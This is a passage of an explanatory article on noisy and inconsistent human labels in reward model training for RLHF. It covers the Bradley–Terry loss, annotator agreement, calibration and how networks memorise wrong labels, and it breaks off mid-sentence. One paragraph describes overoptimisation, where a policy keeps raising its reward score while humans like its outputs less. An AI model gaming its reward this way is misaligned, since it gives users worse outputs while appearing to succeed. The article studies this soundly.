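# Noisy and inconsistent human labels in reward model training

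## How reward models learn from human comparisons, and what label noise is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or good style. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and assigns a single score to any response paired with its prompt. Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write responses that score highly. The score replaces human judgement on responses that nobody reads, so mistakes in the original choices can affect the finished model.

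*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of short video clips, and OpenAI later applied it to text. Training has since come to involve more stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and used preference-based reward models at the end to refine its general behaviour.

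Annotators click the wrong button, guess when two responses look alike, get tired, and differ in taste. Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the judgements they should record. The effect of a noisy label depends on how a reward model turns a choice into a score.

### One comparison, from the annotator to the policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One post in their dataset comes from a veterinary assistant whose neighbourhood has a flea problem. Only a drug called Comfortis has worked, and the writer worries about its side effects. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist. Summary B wrongly states that nothing has worked, but it does convey the writer's search for something that lasts. If an annotator picks B, the dataset stores a preference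 pair, which consists of the post, B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs one number. It processes the post together with B and gives, say, 1.4; for the post with A it gives 0.4. The chosen score minus the rejected score is the margin, here 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns that margin into a probability:

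$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks B, so a margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.731.

Training lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, and the gradient follows by differentiation:

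$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

For the flea pair, the loss is 0.313 and its gradient with respect to the margin is −0.269. A training step therefore raises B's score and lowers A's. The size of the gradient equals the probability the model gave to A being preferred, so it shrinks as the margin grows.

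| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Force on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The table also shows the effect of a labeling mistake. If the annotator had meant B but clicked A, the recorded pair would have a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.731, nearly three times that of the correct label, and it would push the scores in the wrong direction. Labels that contradict the current scores get the most weight, and a large network can end up fitting them.

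One mistake can also affect several pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at once and trained on every pair in each ranking. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and misplacing one response can reverse up to eight of them.

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They maximised

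$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has had some practice. It matters because the reward model is only an approximation: when they relaxed the penalty far enough, the score kept rising while annotators liked the summaries less and less, a failure known as overoptimisation.

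*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) did away with the separate reward model, and because several remedies for noisy labels first appeared as changes to its loss, the idea is worth a few lines. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form: the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to run that formula backwards. The reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels, which leaves

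$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss, with a margin computed from the policy's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) thus trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model, so a wrong label affects the policy directly.

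### Why a surprising label need not be a mistake

Under Bradley and Terry's formula, the better response is more likely to win, but not certain to. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that the stronger one wins. When the scores of two responses differ by 1, about 27 annotators in 100 should choose the lower-scored response, even if none of them makes a mistake.

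These upsets carry information. Suppose 100 people judge the flea summaries, and 73 choose B while 27 choose A. At a margin of 1, the labels for B pull the margin up with a total force of 73 × 0.269, and the labels for A pull it down with a force of 27 × 0.731. Both come to roughly 19.7, so the margin stays where it is. If someone deleted the 27 dissenting labels as errors, the margin would grow for as long as training went on, and the data would no longer show that A was a respectable summary.

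In practice, reward modelling usually compares each response with another only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between chatbots, which at the time had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so one could simply count wins. A reward model has to estimate how votes on a pair would have split from other pairs that resemble it. With only one label, nobody can tell whether a vote for the weaker response reflects a real preference or an error.

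The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it from three assumptions: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and then chooses consistently, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, all the variation is between people. They add that the same formula can be derived by assuming that the randomness comes from the occasion of each judgment instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats both scores as random quantities and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case. A reward model's good fit is therefore no evidence of whether its annotators were careless or merely different from one another.

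### Five ways for a label to go astray

A slip is a label that the annotator would immediately recognise as a mistake, such as clicking A when they meant B. Christiano and colleagues saw that Bradley–Terry handles slips badly, because its probability that the worse option wins shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality widens, whereas people misclick at some steady rate however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so even the clearest comparison is labelled wrongly one time in twenty. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the intended one. Slips are the kind of error for which a single flip rate for the whole dataset makes sense.

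Annotators guess most often when two responses are close in quality. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give an example from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, while the rejected one agrees to help and asks what kind of program the user has in mind. Ten reward models trained on the data gave this pair an average margin of 0.0027. An annotator who has to choose between these responses is guessing, but the dataset records the guess as a firm preference. This kind of noise is instance-dependent, meaning its rate varies from pair to pair. Christiano's team avoided some of it by letting people declare a tie, which the team stored as a soft label with a training target of one half for each response.

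A systematic error recurs in the same direction on similar examples. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, annotators tended to favour summaries that copied sentences from the source, but the researchers wanted something else and often disagreed with them. More labels from the same annotators would have shown the same tendency. A reward model cannot distinguish such a habit from a real preference because the two look identical in the data.

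Differences in taste are not errors. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in neat rhymed couplets and one in looser lines. One reader likes the couplets and another finds them childish, and each label accurately records that reader's view. The minority's labels count as noise if the reward model should capture what most people like, but they are correct if it should serve the person who is asking.

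People also disagree with themselves. The reader who picks the couplets on Monday may pick the looser poem on Friday, after an afternoon of rhymed verse. Lambert lists this among the reasons to doubt that people have fixed preferences to measure, since preferences drift during and after labelling and shift with the framing of the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings. Stiennon and colleagues monitored slow drift by including the same type of comparison in most batches and checking how often annotators favoured each side. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's average was stable but does not show whether individuals were consistent.

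### How often annotators agree

Researchers cannot observe the intended judgement directly, so they instead measure how often two people give the same answer. If both people chose between two options by tossing a coin, they would agree 50% of the time.

For the Reddit summaries, the original paper reports several agreement rates, which depend on who is compared with whom. On one subset, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Later papers have quoted a single rate; *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 76%.

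Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% (±1.5) of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on the company's dialogues.

These figures are some years old, but later ones are similar. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following with four annotators per comparison, reports average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful.

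Some published agreement rates are measured differently. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 0.72, but awards half a point when one of two annotators declares a tie. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the task was to pick the best of several samples, where chance agreement would be well below 50%, so the 38% to 44% agreement between authors and annotators is better than it looks.

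The most detailed recent account is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), in which three to five people judged most pairs on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. The team measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. The team then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples whose judgements averaged out to no preference raised it to 0.878. The last two figures reflect the filtering at least as much as the annotators' consistency, since removing judgements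 that disagree is bound to raise kappa.

The same dataset may contain a systematic error. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, or the stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. The paper discusses both explanations.

### What an agreement rate reveals about the best possible accuracy

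A reward model can match annotators' choices more often than annotators match each other, so 73% agreement between people does not cap a model's accuracy at 73%. Suppose a share $p$ of all annotators would choose response A on some pair. Two annotators drawn at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A model that always picks the majority's choice matches a new annotator with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger, and that is never less than the agreement rate. If 80% would choose A, two annotators agree 68% of the time, and the model matches an annotator 80% of the time.

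For a whole dataset with average agreement $A$, the best attainable accuracy against single labels is between $A$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\bigr)$. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% gives a range from 72.6% to 83.6%. The bottom of the range applies if annotators are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the top applies if every pair splits about 84 to 16. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators who had supplied training data, and 69.6% accurate for annotators from a held-out group. Based on the agreement rate alone, these models may have been close to the best attainable accuracy or more than ten points below it.

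Collecting several labels on the same pair helps more. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would gain nothing if all the disagreement were on pairs that split people evenly, because the majority of three votes on such a pair is as random as a single vote. If instead every annotator and researcher had the same 83% chance of picking the better summary on every pair, voting would raise agreement from 72% to 78%. Both assumptions are oversimplified, and the result covers only the part of the data with enough repeated labels, but it suggests that much of the disagreement there was error that a vote could remove.

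All of this concerns accuracy against the recorded labels, which can understate or overstate accuracy against the intended judgement. A model that is always right scores 84% on a test set where 16% of the labels are wrong. Annotators who share a bias agree with one another, and a reward model that copies the bias does well on their labels. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better labels. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among annotators who had gone through their screening test and 77.3% among a separate group who had not.

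### Confidence and calibration

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, while the loss and policy training also depend on the margin, the difference between the two scores. The model's confidence on a pair is the probability it gives the higher-scoring response, so a margin of 1 means a confidence of 0.731. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.8.

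The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test pairs into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.60 on 40 of 100 pairs and get 22 of them right, or 55%, a gap of 0.05. On the other 60, its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 48 right, or 80%, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. Across all 100 pairs, the model's average confidence is 81%, but its accuracy is 70%.

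Halving every margin doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the two levels of confidence fall to about 0.55 and 0.81, and the calibration error drops below 0.01. Dividing all the margins by one well-chosen number is called temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a study of image and text classifiers, found that other methods rarely did better than this one, despite its simplicity, and that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

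If calibration error is computed on preference pairs with $P(y_c \succ y_r)$ itself as the confidence, every pair above 0.5 counts as correct by construction, and comparing confidence with accuracy is meaningless. Shen and colleagues avoid this by entering each test pair twice, once in each order, and measuring how often the response listed first was the chosen one. When they trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences come from a language model instead of people, the calibration error was 0.183. It fell to 0.086 when they deliberately reversed 30% of the training labels. The reward model had been overconfident, and the corrupted labels lowered its confidence, leaving its probabilities clustered around 0.5.

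## Why networks memorise labels that carry no information

If an annotator chooses between two summaries by tossing a coin, the label contains no information about which one is better and does not help predict the choice on another pair. A large network will often still learn to reproduce that label by memorisation, which means fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen it and does not carry over to unseen examples. Researchers first studied memorisation closely in image classifiers, where they could replace every label with a random one and see whether the network could still fit the training data.

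### Random labels on photographs

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used two standard photograph collections: CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They gave each training image a random class, kept those classes fixed, and trained ordinary networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

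| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | True | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | Random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, test accuracy was at chance, as it had to be. Surprisingly, the small Inception network still reproduced all 50,000 labels in the training set. It has about 1.65 million adjustable parameters, or 33 for every image. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

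Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels. The networks fitted those too, and started converging sooner than on real photographs with random labels. The team suggests that random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each. Long written responses also differ in many details, which a reward model can use to tell them apart.

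The version of the experiment closest to preference data mixed good labels with bad ones. The researchers replaced each CIFAR10 label with a random class with some probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every probability, but test error rose steadily, reaching the chance level of 90% when all the labels were random. At intermediate probabilities, the networks learned the real pattern from the intact labels and memorised the rest.

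The standard defence against overfitting is regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With both turned on, Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random CIFAR10 labels when it had weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the general result was awkward for theory because networks that could in effect represent only simple rules would have had a high training error on random labels.

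Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small two-layer network, with only $2n+d$ weights, can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples that consist of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and places one unit just before each point. A unit outputs zero up to its position, and its output rises after that. The first example activates only the first unit, so that unit's weight can be set to give the first label. The second example activates the first two units, so the second unit's weight can be set to make their combined output match the second label. Repeating this along the line gives every label its own weight, without any general rule. Training need not find this solution, but it evidently finds one that also fits the labels.

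### Shared patterns come first

Networks do not learn real data purely by memorising it. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on partly or wholly noisy data, using networks with 4,096 units in each hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR10. The MNIST networks trained for 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual cases.

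The same experiments showed that regularisation can hinder memorisation while leaving the network able to learn from real data. This is compatible with the ImageNet result. A network can still memorise labels that are all random, even though there is no pattern to learn. But when most labels are correct, slowing memorisation lets the network learn more of the pattern before it fits the noise, and stopping training at the right moment can keep most of the pattern and little of the noise.

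### When memorising a label is worthwhile

Stopping early can make a model less accurate on rare kinds of example, because some labels that look like noise are the only evidence about them. Vitaly Feldman made the case for memorising such labels in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). By his definition, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the whole dataset but would be unlikely to if the example were left out. He argues that a label memorised in this way may also help the model with other examples. Real datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, many of which appear only once, and he argues that a model may have to memorise their labels to get close to the best possible accuracy.

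Fitting a single label can improve a reward model's predictions even when the label might be wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, and only one pair involves a request for a sestina, a strict verse form. If nothing else in the data bears on sestinas, a model that ignores this pair has a 50% chance of being right about a later one. A model that fits the label and applies it to similar pairs has a 90% chance, assuming they have the same right answer.

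A model that memorises useful examples from rare groups also has to memorise mislabelled ones, even though this does not help it. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), Feldman's theory implies that the two kinds of example are statistically indistinguishable during training. For instance, a misclick on an ordinary recipe request and a sound judgement on a sestina both look like labels that the rest of the data fails to predict.

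Later work has extended and qualified the argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately, so memorisation would also help with inputs that are not near copies of training examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising errors may hurt a model when the noise rate is high, and that how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets is unclear. Both cautions matter for preference data, where two annotators commonly disagree on more than a quarter of pairs.

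### How the preference loss leads to memorisation

Reward models tend towards memorisation because each pair pushes up its own margin $m$ with a force of $1-\sigma(m)$. Suppose 10 labels in every 100 are reversed, and the model has learned the general pattern well enough to score the better response 3 higher than the worse one in every pair. The 90 correctly labelled pairs then exert a total force of 4.3, while the 10 mislabelled pairs exert 9.5 in the opposite direction, more than twice as much.

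For a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the two forces is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{m}$$

so the influence of the wrong labels grows exponentially with the difference the model has learned. The following figures show what happens to 100 such pairs as that difference widens.

| Learned difference | Force from 90 correct labels | Force from 10 wrong labels | Net force on the shared pattern |
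|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 2.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9.5 | −5.3 |

The forces balance at a difference of about 2.2, where the model gives the better response a 90% chance of winning. The model is well calibrated there, since 90% of the labels favour that response. A model that could learn only the shared pattern would stay at this point, with an average loss of 0.325 per pair. A model can reduce the loss further only by treating individual pairs differently.

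A simplified reward model shows how that happens. Let the score be a weighted sum of features of the response, so that the margin on pair $i$ is $m_i = \sum_k w_k d_{ik}$, where $d_{ik}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the chosen response minus the amount in the rejected one. The total force on a weight $w_k$ is then

$$\sum_i \bigl(1-\sigma(m_i)\bigr)\,d_{ik}$$

A feature that all the pairs share, such as whether the response answers the question, has a value of +1 in the 90 correctly labelled pairs and −1 in the 10 mislabelled ones. At a difference of 2.2, the sum is 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0, so the feature's weight stops changing.

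Suppose an unusual phrase occurs only in the recorded winner of one mislabelled pair. Its sum has a single term, 0.9, so the weight on the phrase rises. Once the weight passes 2.2, the model reproduces the annotator's mistaken ranking. No other response contains the phrase, so no other margin changes and the model has learned nothing it can use on other pairs.

Correctly labelled pairs have peculiarities too, but the force on each of those is only 0.1, so the mislabelled pairs are memorised about nine times as fast at first. If training continues long enough, every margin grows, because the loss approaches zero only as the margins go to infinity. The same arithmetic explains the order of events in the image experiments. At the start, the 100 pairs exert a combined force of 40 on the shared weight, while the force on the weight for any one pair's peculiarity is only 0.5.

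Real networks are more complicated, because their features change during training and seldom belong to just one pair. Memorising a pair therefore tends to shift the scores of similar pairs, which is one way it does damage. The calculation also depends only on whether a label contradicts the general pattern. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer, training pushes the network strongly to fit a vote for a short one, whether that vote was considered or a misclick.

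### One comparison and an infinite score

Memorisation can cause serious errors even when every annotator answers sincerely. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) demonstrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three options, each with its own score. The true score is 1 for option 1 and 0 for options 2 and 3. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. All choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

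Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\log(731/269)$, which is 1.0, the true value. For the pair compared only once, the fitted difference is infinite whichever option wins. If option 1 wins, the loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(r_1-r_3)$, which keeps falling as $r_1-r_3$ grows. If option 3 wins, the loss keeps falling as $r_3-r_1$ grows. Option 3 wins with probability 0.27, in which case the fitted difference has the wrong sign and a policy trained to maximise the score would choose option 3, which is worth 0, over option 1.

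An infinite gap between scores is harmful even when it favours the right option. If training stops when the gap reaches 10, the model's average loss on fresh comparisons of options 1 and 3 is 7.3 if it favours option 3, and 2.7 if it correctly favours option 1. With the true scores, the average loss would be 0.58. The model that favours option 1 ranks the options perfectly, but its loss is high because it gives almost no chance to option 3 being preferred, which happens 27% of the time.

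Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores' expected loss on new data exceeds that of the true scores by any chosen amount. Their proof compares options 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$ and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that the rare comparison appears exactly once is $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 then wins is at least 0.26. The product of these two bounds is just over 0.09.

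This is consistent with the classical result, also stated in the paper, that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as data accumulates if the way of choosing comparisons is fixed. In the theorem, the problem changes with $n$, and the rare comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows. This resembles a large preference dataset, where more data usually means more prompts with one label each. The paper also states that with more than three options, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can be made close to 1.

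The example leaves out generalisation to new responses, which is the purpose of a reward model. Its three scores are separate numbers, so learning about option 2 doesn't affect the score of option 3, whereas a network can score a new response using what it learned from thousands of similar ones. The difference in scores also becomes infinite only if scores are unbounded and training never stops. How much of the problem remains in a real network depends on how isolated its training pairs are, and that has to be found by experiment.

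### Why reward models often train for a single epoch

Zhu and colleagues report that Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem with InstructGPT, finding that a reward model could generally train for only one epoch before its loss on test data could start to rise. This fits the account above. In the first epoch every pair is new, so the network lowers its loss most by learning what the pairs have in common. From the second epoch on, it can also lower the loss by recognising pairs from earlier epochs.

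Zhu and colleagues tested whether chance alone could produce this behaviour in a network. They used a fully trained reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for true human preference. It relabelled Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues under the Bradley–Terry formula, and smaller reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were trained on the results. With the ordinary loss, the small models began to overfit after one or two epochs. The new labels contained no annotator errors, so the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes was enough to cause overfitting. Test accuracy fell much less on a second dataset, which consisted of Reddit summaries.

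They also offer an explanation of why stopping early works. If all the options start with equal scores, a single gradient step on the whole dataset makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option example, if option 3 wins its only comparison, its balance is +1. Option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461, and option 2 has a balance of −462. Option 1 therefore scores far higher than the other two, and option 3's single win has little effect.

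The balances are a crude measure, however. Options 2 and 3 are equally good, yet they end up 463 units apart because one took part in a thousand comparisons and the other in one. In practice, an epoch consists of many small steps through a network, so the theorem is only a rough analogue of real training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a single step may leave the scores far from their true values. Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, continues training but gradually replaces the recorded labels with the model's predictions.

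### What reward models memorise

This suggests that a reward model should mostly memorise its noisy labels. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) applied Feldman's idea to real reward models, using two collections of human preferences, and the results were less clear-cut. The first collection, PRISM, has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. Users rated each response from 1 to 100, and the responses at the start of a conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The second is called Community in the paper, and the part used in the study has 770 users and 137,000 pairs. All its responses came from one model, and users picked the best of four.

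The measure is counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, the researchers estimated the average probability a reward model gives to the recorded choice when the pair is in its training data, and subtracted the average when the pair is absent:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair in training data}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair held out}\bigr]$$

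A pair with an average of 0.95 when included in training and 0.90 when held out scores 0.05, because the model could have predicted the label from other pairs. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.30 scores 0.65, so the model must have memorised its label.

To estimate the two averages, the researchers trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. They held out all of a user's conversations together, so that a model could not learn that user's tastes from the rest. Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The researchers trained 22.5 million parameters added to it, which is still hundreds for every pair in PRISM.

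Training ran for three epochs, deliberately past the point of best accuracy. After one epoch, the models were 65% accurate on unseen PRISM pairs and 72% on Community. After three, accuracy had fallen to 63% and 69%. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the pairs began to repeat. The second-epoch problem from InstructGPT therefore also appears on newer data, although the drop in accuracy is small.

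Most pairs were not memorised in this sense, since the models predicted them well whether or not they had trained on them. To find out what distinguished the rest, the team described each pair by 84 automatically measured features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, along with information about the users and the responding models. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from these descriptions and used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to see which features mattered. The descriptions explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community.

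Some of what the reward models memorised came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. The reward models were not given the names, but they learned which models' styles users tended to like. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, a reward model usually got the pair wrong unless it had been trained on that pair. In Community, memorisation was high for users who had at most finished secondary school. These users wrote English as proficiently as the others and discussed the same range of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers concluded that the reward models were memorising a trait of that group through its prompts and choices.

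The models also relied on simple rules of thumb, mainly that longer and more compliant answers are preferred. In PRISM, length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the predictions for held-out pairs as to those for training pairs. The models had to memorise only the pairs that broke the rule. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models also learned a general preference for answers that comply with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a refusal. This roughly matches the gradient calculation, since each of these pairs contradicts the general pattern.

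The third finding is harder to reconcile with the calculation. Models memorised pairs most when users strongly preferred one response. As the gap between a user's two ratings widened, the model's performance rose steadily on pairs it had trained on, but hardly changed on held-out pairs except at the extremes. In PRISM, the gap contributed about three times as much to predictions for training pairs as for held-out pairs. If models mainly memorised noise, we would expect them to memorise pairs with narrow gaps most, because annotators guess mostly when two responses are close.

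Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The loss for PRISM included the user's rating gap, sorted into four levels from 0 to 1, following a technique from Meta's Llama 2. The paper's appendix shows this term being added, whereas Llama 2 subtracts it. If the code also subtracts it, a pair at level 1 needs a score difference one point larger than a pair at level 0 to reach the same loss. At a score difference of 2, the loss gradient has a magnitude of 0.269 for a pair at level 1 and 0.119 for a pair at level 0, so training gives more weight to pairs with wide gaps. Verhoeven and colleagues quote the Llama 2 team's observation that the term helps on clearly different responses and hurts on similar ones.

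It probably does not explain everything, because Community showed the same pattern and has no ratings to put into the loss. For Community, the researchers estimated preference strength from the choices of different users who saw the same prompt. According to the main text, this information was available to the reward model only indirectly. The estimate draws on a small share of the data, though, because users received a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time.

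Other weaknesses affect all three findings. The estimates of memorisation are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. Holding out whole users risks confusing differences between pairs with differences between people, although memorisation varied much more within each user's pairs than between users. The links to features are associations, and the paper does not claim that they are causal. Repeating the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results with slightly more memorisation, but the paper draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Training a small added set of parameters also tends to produce less memorisation than training the whole network.

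If the finding about strong preferences holds up, pairs that are easy for a user are not necessarily easy for a reward model. The users had firm opinions on these pairs, but the reward models did little better on them than on other unseen pairs. A firm opinion can depend on something the model cannot infer from the rest of the data, such as a personal dislike of lists, and the model then has to memorise the label just as it would a misclick. The study did not identify which labels were mistakes, so it cannot show how much of what the models memorised was noise.

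Verhoeven and colleagues regard the pattern as a waste of capacity. They think an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the subtle or controversial ones. This makes sense if people choose carefully between similar responses. But if they are mostly guessing, as on the pair about running routines that ten reward models could barely separate, the model would use its capacity to memorise mostly random labels.

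## The view that random errors mostly average out

One way to handle noisy labels is to leave them in the dataset, because a reward model can memorise some wrong labels and still learn the pattern that the correct ones share. If the wrong labels have no consistent bias, they should cancel out over many pairs, and the better response should still get the higher score. Leaving them in also avoids the cost of relabelling and the risk of deleting sincere minority votes, which are hard to tell apart from mistakes.

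### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would choose response A over response B, and each label then has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of ending up reversed. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so the recorded share is

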